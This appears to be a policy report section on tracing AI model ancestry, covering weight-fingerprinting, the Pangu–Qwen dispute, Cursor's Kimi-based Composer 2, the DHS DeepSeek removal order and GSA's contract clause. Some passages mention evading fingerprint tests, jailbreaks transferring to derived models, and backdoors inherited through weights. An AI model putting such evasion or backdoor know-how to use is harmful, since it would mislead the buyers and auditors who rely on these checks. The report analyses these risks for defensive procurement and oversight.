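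Other disguises damage the model or are only partly effective. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the part of a Llama model that their method examines. Once the noise was as large as the original values, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, about the result of guessing, but the method still detected the relationship easily. They also replaced a small Qwen model's tokenizer and retrained the model. The method detected no relationship after 1.64 billion tokens of training, but a clear one after 3.28 billion. They acknowledge that some combinations of changes might evade the method.

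*FNF* (2026) describes another fingerprint that survived the reordering and rescaling of weights. The fingerprint also recognised SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers stacked copied layers from Mistral-7B to turn 32 layers into 48. But the paper reports that a widely used measure of similarity between networks gave high scores to clearly unrelated models, so a tester who used it could accuse an innocent supplier.

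Merging models by averaging their weights dilutes what is unique to each parent but not the base they share, so a test on the weights should find that base more easily than the individual parents. If a developer instead copies whole components from another model, a tester can look for matches component by component. Zhu and colleagues did this with StripedHyena-Nous-7B and found components that it probably shared with Mistral-7B.

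A buyer who can negotiate access to the weights, even through an independent auditor, therefore gets a much stronger check than one who can only send questions. But no test of weights would reveal a teacher model that supplied only training text, so the buyer still depends on the developer's records for that.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A dispute in July 2025 shows how hard it can be to act on a fingerprint that the supplier contests. On 30 June the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its specialised parts for each token. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

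In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the group measured how widely the weights in each layer's attention mechanism (the part that relates tokens to each other) were spread around their average. This gave a curve for each model from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, whereas most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave close matches for known descendants, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made from an ordinary one.

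Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Its laboratory said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged drawing on other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards in doing so. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, although The Decoder notes that an archived copy remained available.

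The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove copying. Yoon and colleagues do not say how often unrelated models would score as high as 0.927. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two smooth curves can match closely by chance. The group also compared twelve models, which makes 66 pairs. If one unrelated pair in a hundred scored that high, the chance of at least one accidental match among 66 unrelated pairs would be about 50%.

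Later research gives some support to each side. On the benchmark Zhang and Goldstein used, HonestAGI's method was the best of the four older ones, finding 99.2% of related pairs with a 1% false alarm rate. But Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested it on different models and found that it often could not distinguish unrelated models from models in the same series. Models in a series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, differ in size but have similar designs and training methods, so their weights can show similar patterns even if neither started from the other's. Some of the resemblance might have come from Huawei closely following Qwen's published design and training methods, though nobody has shown that Huawei did this.

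In its paper, the group also accuses Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggests that staff knew about the copying. The group's measurements don't support these claims, because similar weights are not evidence of what anyone knew or intended.

Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and still listed its origin as unclear. It would also remain unclassified under the standard of Chang and colleagues, who accept a claim of descent only with official documentation of the parent and the method, a check of the checkpoints, or an authoritative outside analysis. Huawei could provide the strongest evidence by letting an independent auditor examine checkpoints from early in training. A model that began from random weights should show no match with Qwen at that stage. South Korea's government faced a similar problem when it had to check the origins of models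 in a national contest.

Alibaba and Huawei are both Chinese, so a rule that excludes Chinese models would exclude Pangu whether or not it was derived from Qwen2.5-14B. Its ancestry would matter to a buyer who had found a vulnerability in Qwen2.5-14B and needed to know whether Pangu might share it, but that buyer could test Pangu for it without waiting for the dispute to end.

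## Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: an undisclosed base model

Composer 2 is a model that writes and edits software in Cursor, the coding tool of the American company Anysphere (also commonly called Cursor). Anysphere released it in March 2026 without naming a base model. Within days, users found a reference to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and both companies confirmed the connection. Huawei, by contrast, denied that Pangu came from Qwen, so outsiders had to argue from measurements of the weights.

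### The launch and the discovery

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) promised "frontier-level" coding for $0.50 per million input tokens. At the time, Anthropic charged $5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI $2.50 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor attributed the improvement over its earlier models to its "first continued pretraining run", meaning further training on a large amount of text. A specialist could tell from this that there was a base model, but not whose it was. Cursor later added a link to a technical report that names Kimi, but in early April the post itself still didn't mention it.

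In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer asked whether the model was a fine-tuned Kimi K2.5. Other users had reportedly seen the name in a web address the software used. Moonshot answered first, in a statement of 20 March that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. The company congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then confirmed this.

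Cursor had avoided the same question before. When it released the first Composer in October 2025, Willison (2025) noticed that the announcement did not mention a base model. A Cursor researcher was asked directly whether Composer was a fine-tune of an open model and replied that the team's main focus was reinforcement learning. The researcher flatly denied a rumour that an earlier preview model came from xAI's Grok.

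### How much of the model was Cursor's work

Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If Moonshot used an amount *m* and Cursor an amount *c*, then

*m* / (*m* + *c*) = 1/4, so *c* = 3*m*.

This is far more retraining, relative to the base, than in the experiments on whether backdoors and jailbreaks survive fine-tuning, so those results may overstate what Composer 2 inherited. But the amount of compute does not show which of Kimi's behaviors the retraining removed. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes continued training of Kimi's weights on a large dataset of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The only new part of the model it mentions is a set of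 layers that speed up answers.

Composer 2 improved most over Kimi K2.5 on the kind of work Cursor trained it for. On Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% Moonshot had reported for Kimi. But Kimi scored 65.1% when Cursor ran it in its own software, so the measured gain depends partly on the setup.

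The report also explains how Cursor chose its base. It compares three candidates, all of them Chinese.

| Candidate | Developer | Coding questions answered correctly | Error in tracking changes to a file (lower is better) | Error in predicting Cursor's own code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
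| GLM-5 | Z.ai, also called Zhipu | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek's model did better on two of the three measures, but Cursor preferred Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. None of these tests covered insecure code, political bias or backdoors. Cursor may have checked for them separately, but a customer could not assume it had.

The report also mentions a Qwen model, which Cursor used to study its training method. Qwen is not an ancestor of Composer 2, so a buyer who inferred the ancestry from the model names in the report would get it wrong.

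### What the licence required

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence, which normally lets people use software almost as they like. The modification, which the customer on Cursor's forum quoted, requires a company to "prominently display" the Kimi name if a commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

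*Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Cursor brought its new owner, SpaceX, $608 million in revenue between 14 August and the end of September. That is about $380 million a month, or 19 times the threshold, but it does not show what Cursor earned in March.

Moonshot said Cursor accessed Kimi through the American hosting company Fireworks AI as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". It did not accuse Cursor of breaking the licence. A separate agreement could have replaced the display requirement, but Moonshot did not say whether one had.

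Customers cannot rely on a clause like this to learn a model's ancestry. It exists for the original developer's benefit and applies only to large products, and the developer can waive it privately.

### What a customer could have learned

If Cursor had named Kimi K2.5 at the launch, a customer could have looked up its known weaknesses and tested Composer 2 for them. CEIAS, for example, found that Kimi often gave official Chinese positions instead of answers on some political subjects. Political answers matter little in a coding tool, but CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest testing whether the code becomes less secure when a prompt mentions Tibet or Falun Gong. A security team could also have tried jailbreaks developed on Kimi, since Tan and colleagues found that such attacks often work on a model's descendants.

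Customers could not have learned from the base model's name who could read their code. Moonshot said the model was hosted on Fireworks' platform. According to the technical report, the servers that generated answers during reinforcement learning were in the United States and Europe, but those servers were used for training, and customers' requests could have gone elsewhere. To confirm that no data reached Moonshot, a customer would have had to examine Cursor's contracts and data flows.

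Cursor's practices matter more for data access than its choice of base model. Cursor says on its product page, *Composer*, that it uses real user interactions as a reward signal and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. A customer's security test may therefore apply to weights that Cursor has already replaced, even though the statement "built on Kimi K2.5" remains true.

Naming the base model would also not have revealed what Cursor added to it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about the next version, lists the data for Cursor's further training as undisclosed. A flaw in the model could come from that data as easily as from Moonshot's.

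### From Cursor to Grok Build

Cursor was more open about Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, and listed "Built on Kimi K2.5" among its features. On the product page, Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85%. If it calculated that share the same way as before, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as went into the base model, up from three times for Composer 2.

SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August in a deal valuing Cursor at $60 billion. It renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November. On 5 December the product page carried a banner with the new name but still offered Composer 2.5 and listed Kimi K2.5 as that model's base. A customer who judged the product by its brand or its owner's nationality would not have guessed the model's base.

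Grok Build has no single ancestry, because users choose among several models. EconoTimes' *Grok Build Adds OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Models to Terminal Coding Agent* (2026) describes Grok 4.7 as the flagship and lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as alternatives. A government agency that wanted to know whether its staff used a descendant of Kimi would have to ask which models they had selected.

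Cursor's work on Grok does not make Kimi an ancestor of Grok. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained the model together, but they could have done so without Kimi's weights. Cursor also says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If that model replaces Composer 2.5, Cursor's product will no longer contain weights derived from Kimi. The new model could still pick up some of Kimi's traits if Cursor trains it on text generated by Composer.

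Cursor's clearest supply problem in 2026 came from an American company, OpenAI, which announced in August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI later extended the access without giving an end date. Moonshot cannot cut off access to the copies of Kimi that other companies have downloaded.

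### Chinese base models in other products

Cursor's choice of a Chinese base was not unusual. Meinhardt and colleagues counted new derivative models on Hugging Face and found that most were built on Chinese models. Their count is a poor estimate of the Chinese share of commercial products, however, because it would miss models like Composer, which is available only through Cursor's products, and it gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a model with a million users.

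The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and published a joint report on 20 November 2026. They found that this use is already widespread and that much of it is hard to track. Their three case studies were Anysphere, the rental platform Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. These cases show that large companies build on Chinese models, but three examples chosen for investigation cannot show how many others do.

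Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so a search of their payments to suppliers would not have revealed the Chinese models.

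### Pressure from Congress

The House investigation began on 29 April 2026, five weeks after Cursor confirmed its use of Kimi. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees asked Anysphere and Airbnb how they used Chinese models, why they had chosen them, and what they had discussed with the developers. In their letter to Anysphere, quoted by MeriTalk, the committees warned of a growing risk that software used in the economy, the government and the defence industry would come to depend on Chinese laboratories. The warning concerned future dependence and did not identify an agency that used Composer.

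In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees' chairmen accepted that companies had commercial reasons for their choices, such as competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. The November report finds that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. Cursor's list of candidates fits this finding.

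In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison works best for the difficulty of switching, since they estimate that replacing a model can take months. It works less well for the supplier's control, because a network operator usually needs its supplier for maintenance and software updates, while a company that runs downloaded weights does not.

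The foreword also warns that renamed models spread while "carrying the original model's training and behavior without disclosing its origin". Composer 2 is a good example of the missing disclosure. But the claim about behaviour is too strong, because later training can remove a trait. Microsoft, for example, removed most of DeepSeek-R1's censorship by training the model further.

Some of the report's most alarming evidence concerns a different danger, the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks. It describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, and warns that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks. Criminals can download these models whether or not American companies build products on them, so discouraging companies like Cursor from using them would do little to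 prevent such attacks.

The committees recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats and punishing Chinese developers that copy American models without permission. A committee report does not legally bind private companies, and Bot Mutiny found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts of this report it reviewed. Congress has more direct influence over what federal agencies buy.

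The pressure did affect Anysphere. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company told the committees it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk". The reason it gave was Kimi's country of origin, not a flaw found in Kimi or Composer. This may still be a sensible business decision, since customers and Congress can punish a company for where its base model comes from, however well the model behaves. Two weeks after the report, Grok Build's customers could still choose Composer 2.5.

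## The US order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered US civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they already used. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Officials could read that phrase to cover only services that run DeepSeek's models. They could also read it to include an American model built from DeepSeek's weights, or even a payroll program whose author used DeepSeek to help write the code.

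### The statute behind the order

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which became law on 21 December 2018, according to Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?*. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* recounts that in 2017 DHS barred federal agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Congress responded by passing the act, which set up a standing procedure.

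Under this procedure, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from several agencies, investigates suppliers that may endanger federal systems. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council takes referrals from inside and outside the government and reviews public and non-public information. The council can recommend exclusion, which stops agencies from buying a product, or removal, which requires them to replace it. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

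A supplier has few ways to contest an order once an official has issued it. Outsiders may also be unable to judge the case against the supplier, because some of the evidence can be secret. In the DeepSeek notice, DHS cites the council's recommendation "and affiliated evidence" but does not make clear how much of that evidence is public.

The first order under the act came in 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' purchases. Most of the legal commentary on what such orders require dates from that case.

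### What agencies have to do

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order as Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. DHS published it nearly three months later, on 20 October, as document 2026-21447 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it at length. Agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also remove the products from their systems or apply for an exception.

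Bot Mutiny's account of the order includes third-party products in the instruction to remove, but not in the instruction to stop buying. This probably makes little difference, since an agency would gain nothing by buying a product it had to remove at once.

The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems or to systems that hold the most tightly restricted intelligence. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

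An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order being issued. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to work critical to its mission, and describe any other ways of limiting the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, approves or rejects the request. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. Counting from 24 July puts the deadline on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order, while counting from publication puts it on 19 December.

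The order may need an exception even for work that serves its purpose. NIST is a civilian agency, and its AI centre has tested several DeepSeek models for security flaws. If the centre runs them on NIST's own systems, the order seems to require NIST to remove them.

Until agencies remove the products, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep more detailed logs and flag unusual activity. These precautions are much better suited to the app than to a copy of the weights on an agency's own server.

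### What contractors have to do

Orders under the 2018 act apply to contractors through a standard federal contract clause, FAR 52.204-30. According to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a note by the law firm PilieroMazza, a contractor may not provide a prohibited product to the government or use one in performing the contract. The contractor must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for orders while the contract runs.

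It is unclear what counts as "use". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review about the Acronis order complained that contractors had to guess and did not know whether they had to report any use they discovered. The lawyers recommended that a company first check whether an order applies to its work, then make a reasonable inquiry into whether it sells or uses the supplier's products.

This inquiry is fairly easy when the supplier sends invoices. It is harder with DeepSeek because its free weights, like those of the Qwen models Airbnb uses, leave no payment records. A contractor would have to ask its software suppliers which base models they use, and those suppliers might have to ask their own.

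The clause also affects software that a contractor writes for an agency. If one of the contractor's programmers asks a DeepSeek model for help, the contractor has arguably used a DeepSeek product in performing the contract. The clause would then prohibit using the model even if the finished software contained nothing from DeepSeek. If the agency instead buys a commercial program whose author used DeepSeek a year earlier, whether it may keep the program depends on what the order means by third-party products.

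### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could mean

Bot Mutiny reports no definition of the phrase, and journalists' paraphrases of it differ in meaning. Bot Mutiny refers to products "built on DeepSeek implementations". *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, refers to products "developed using DeepSeek". The first wording presumably covers only products that contain a DeepSeek model, while the second could also cover products that do not. The lawyers' notes on Acronis do not settle the question, because they concern ordinary software rather than models that other companies can retrain.

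In software, an implementation is usually a working version of a design, so a "DeepSeek implementation" is most naturally a DeepSeek model that someone has installed and is running. But a company can use a running model to develop a product either by including it in the product or by using it to help make the product.

This leaves at least four possible readings, each of which covers everything in the one before it:

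1. DeepSeek's own service: products that send requests to servers run by DeepSeek.
2. Published weights: also products that run DeepSeek's weights, unaltered, on other servers.
3. Derived weights: also products whose weights someone made by retraining, merging or compressing DeepSeek's.
4. Any help: also products that someone made with help from a DeepSeek model, for instance with its training text or its code.

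| Product | What DeepSeek contributed | Narrowest reading that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Nothing | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as published by DeepSeek | The final training | Not needed, because it is DeepSeek's own product |
| The same model, hosted by NVIDIA | The weights | Published weights |
| NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B | The starting weights and help in selecting exercises | Derived weights |
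| Hugging Face's OpenR1-Distill-7B | Training text | Any help |
| A payroll program | Some of the code | Any help |

Civilian agencies may still use Qwen2.5-Math-7B because the order names a company, not a country. The order bars them from using DeepSeek's distilled version because DeepSeek trained and published it, even though its weights started as Alibaba's. NVIDIA, a third party, hosts the same distilled model as a service. An agency would have a good argument for keeping that service only if the relevant phrase in the order were limited to DeepSeek's own servers, and even then DHS could reply that the model is still a DeepSeek product.

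AceReason-Nemotron-7B is the hardest case. Its publisher is American and changed the weights, but the model card names DeepSeek's checkpoint, so an agency could easily trace the connection. If DHS means the order to cover derived weights, the agency must remove this model, as well as Perplexity's R1 1776 and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, even though both companies retrained R1 to remove a fault that worried Americans.

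A less open developer would be harder to catch, because tests for shared weights cannot show whether one model was derived from another or both came from the same base model. An undocumented relative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have come from Alibaba's checkpoint or from DeepSeek's version of it. If the order is read to cover derived weights, only a model derived from DeepSeek's version would be illegal.

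Nobody could enforce the widest reading of the order consistently, because finished code does not reliably show which model helped write it and programmers seldom keep records. This reading would also treat OpenR1-Distill-7B, which learned from a large amount of R1's text, the same as a program in which R1 corrected one line. Even without such cases, third-party implementations are a major tracking challenge, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

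Of the four, the reading that covers derived weights probably fits DHS's purpose best. It covers products that send data to DeepSeek and products that might contain something DeepSeek put in the weights. It leaves out products that were only trained on DeepSeek's text or only contain code it wrote. Those products could have a hidden flaw, but it is much less likely to have been passed on by accident. DHS could settle the question by adding a definition. Without one, a cautious agency has reason to remove AceReason-Nemotron-7B, while another could keep it under the same wording.

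### Which of the cited risks apply to a local copy

Most of the order's reasons concern DeepSeek's app and servers. The table compares these reasons with a case where an American agency runs downloaded weights on its own server in the United States.

| Risk cited by DHS | Does it apply to a local copy? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | No, because the agency uses its own |
| Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to private companies' infrastructure | Not to the agency's data, which DeepSeek does not hold |
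| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track users | No, because the agency needs no DeepSeek account |
| Prompts may transfer sensitive data to China | No, unless the model has a hidden disposition to send data out and a network connection that allows it |
| The iOS app has critical vulnerabilities | No, although the agency's own software may have others |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Yes |

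Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, also lists potential malware among the order's main concerns. The term could mean ordinary malware that an attacker hides in a weights file, since some older formats can run program code when a user opens the file. Agencies can largely avoid this by using formats that store only numbers. The term could also mean a backdoor in the weights themselves, which changing the file format would not remove.

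The concern about "other security vulnerabilities" is easier to support. NIST's tests found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than American ones, and running them on an American server does not make them more resistant. But this risk matters mainly when a model works as an agent that reads untrusted text and can act on it. The risk would be much lower for an agency that used a local copy, without network access, to sort old documents.

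The evidence in the order also seems to concern the service more than the weights. According to Bot Mutiny, the footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report, and an analysis of the iOS app by the security company NowSecure, among other sources. Neither the privacy policy nor the app analysis can show what is in the weights. DHS writes only that the models "may" contain malware, and no one has publicly documented a planted backdoor in a DeepSeek model. For a local copy, the order therefore depends mostly on a possible but unproven risk.

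A model derived from DeepSeek's raises the same risk indirectly. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, for example, could still contain an inherited backdoor after NVIDIA's reinforcement learning. An agency could scan the weights and test the finished model, but the order, as reported, does not grant an exception just because a model passes.

Agencies still have practical reasons to ban local copies along with the app. A simple ban is easier for staff to understand, and an agency that allowed some installations would have to check that each one was isolated. These reasons are weaker for models descended from DeepSeek's, because a ban on them is harder to enforce. An agency can quickly block DeepSeek's website, but to find every product that contains DeepSeek weights, it has to trace the ancestry of any model in the products it buys.

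### Earlier bans and other laws

The first restrictions mainly limited access to DeepSeek from government equipment. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes similar action by American states. One governor's executive order prohibited state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on government devices, and anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks. The order also applied to contractors working on state equipment. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed banning other Chinese models from state devices too.

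These measures are well suited to keeping officials' questions off Chinese servers. A ban on downloading "DeepSeek's AI" could also cover the published weights, but none of the measures clearly covers a model that another company built from those weights.

A Senate bill on federal agencies was similarly narrow. According to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covered the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company that High Flyer owns. An agency could have run NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B under the bill, since that model is neither DeepSeek's application nor a service from High Flyer.

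Congress went further in the defence act it passed in December 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the restriction for defence contracts covers AI that DeepSeek developed, and can also cover technology that High Flyer "supported" or in which it indirectly owns 20%, as well as "successor AI" from DeepSeek and High Flyer's affiliates. Freshfields expects that contractors and their suppliers will have to certify that they comply. A false certification could expose them to penalties under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

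These tests depend on money and corporate control, not on where a model's weights came from. High Flyer does not own NVIDIA, and it would be a stretch to say that it "supported" one of the world's richest companies by publishing a free model. Freshfields describes "successor AI" as AI developed by DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates, which would leave out a successor made by NVIDIA, even though the term sounds as if it covers descendants. But the act could cover a model from a company that High Flyer partly owned, even if that company had trained every weight itself. The DHS order would cover that model only if the company counted as an affiliate of DeepSeek or had used a DeepSeek implementation.

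The proposed No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would replace action against one company with a general list of AI developed by companies tied to China and other countries that US law treats as foreign adversaries. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would compile the list, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it without an exception. The list would cover Alibaba and Moonshot, which the DeepSeek order does not. But the bill, like the order, goes by who developed the model, so whether it covered an American company's retrained Qwen would depend on whether officials still regarded Alibaba as the developer.

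Of these measures, the DHS order therefore has the wording that most readily covers descendants. Oddly, it also names fewer companies than some of the others. A civilian agency may have to remove an American model with DeepSeek ancestry while keeping a model that comes directly from Alibaba.

### China's response

The Chinese foreign ministry objected on the day the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security and politicising technology and trade, and said China would protect its companies' rights. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

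Mao did not distinguish DeepSeek's own service from local copies and descendants of its models. The objection is weak against a ban on the service, because a government has an obvious interest in keeping its employees' questions off servers under another government's authority. The objection is stronger against a ban on local copies, for which DHS offers less evidence, and on descendants that other companies have retrained and tested.

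Politics may have influenced both governments. Chan reports that the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November, with AI expected on the agenda, and that Beijing had proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models the week before. In September, US agencies had also accused DeepSeek of copying American models through distillation, but the order does not cite it.

### The same statute and Anthropic

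The 2018 act does not require a supplier to be foreign. In 2026 the Defense Department also used it against Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, together with a separate law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Section 3252 applies to defence purchases involving national security systems and does not stop contractors from doing business with Anthropic outside that work. In July a federal district court's injunction was blocking the designation under section 3252.

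The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later upheld the department's decision to remove Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says the ruling relies on a broad reading of the act, and suggests that it could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

The case shows that excluding a supplier can affect more than the products an agency buys. According to Mondaq's article on Claude, contractors had struggled to tell whether they could still use Anthropic's tools themselves, do business involving them, or deliver them under a contract or subcontract. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors after the ruling to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Mayer Brown gave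 narrower advice, telling contractors to read each request to certify compliance line by line before signing.

A contractor asked to certify that it uses nothing "developed using DeepSeek implementations" would have good reason to follow that advice. If the government applied the same wording to Anthropic and read it as broadly as possible, it would exclude every program written with Claude's help. The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not concern that wording, but a court that reads the act broadly may give DHS considerable freedom to decide the DeepSeek order's scope.

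## The US General Services Administration's AI contract clause

The DeepSeek order names one company, but in 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a rule on foreign AI for suppliers in general. Other federal agencies buy goods and services through contracts that GSA negotiates, so its standard terms affect much of what the government buys. The rule is part of a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, whose main purpose is to protect government data. GSA first proposed banning all foreign AI, then replaced that proposal with tests of who develops and controls a model.

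### The ban in the March draft

GSA released the first draft of the clause on 6 March as part of a routine update to its standing contracts, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. GSA was acting on OMB M-25-22, a White House memorandum about buying AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

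GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", meaning systems developed and produced in the United States. It prohibited foreign systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

GSA did not define "components", but a model's starting weights would be hard to exclude. The law firm Jenner & Block warned contractors that the ban extended to foreign open-source model components. The ban would therefore have covered AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA made by retraining weights that Alibaba and DeepSeek had developed. It would also have covered an American product built on a model from the French company Mistral. GSA would not have had to show that either product was riskier than one with purely American ancestors, so the clause used ancestry only as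 a proxy for nationality.

The draft required less information than such a ban would need. A contractor would have had 30 days after winning a contract to disclose every AI system it used in the work. A company whose programmers used Cursor could have complied by listing "Composer 2", without knowing that the model was built on Kimi.

The contractor also had to disclose whether anyone had modified a system to comply with a foreign government's rules. This requirement comes closer to covering traits that a model inherits. If Alibaba trained a Qwen chat model to follow Chinese censorship rules, a product built on that model arguably contains such a modification. But to disclose it, the contractor would have to know that the product was built on Qwen and that Alibaba had trained the model this way.

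At the industry's request, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April, and it left the clause out of that update.

### The tests in the June draft

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. In place of the ban, contractors had to "maximize" their use of language models that met several criteria. Three lawyers at Holland & Knight, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, summarise them as follows:

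- US developer: a company incorporated in the United States and subject to US law develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign compulsion: no foreign government can force anyone to hand over government data, or operational details that could compromise the model.
- No adversary control: nobody under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government develops or operates the core model, the data storage or the parts that generate output. The draft took its definition of an adversary from a Commerce Department list that includes China.
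- Incidental foreign components: open-source components, published research and minor outside services may come from abroad if they bring no security risk and no foreign control that would break the other criteria.

The new criteria separate concerns that the March ban had lumped together. Suppose an American contractor fine-tunes a Qwen model and runs it on its own servers in Virginia. Alibaba never receives the agency's questions, so Beijing cannot force it to hand them over, and the model meets the criterion on compulsion. The model has a US developer only if "develops" refers to the last company that trained it rather than to every company that did. The criterion on adversary control is the hardest to meet. Alibaba developed the weights that the contractor started from, and officials may well regard Alibaba as subject to the Chinese government's influence. The contractor could hardly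 call those weights incidental, since the whole model is derived from them.

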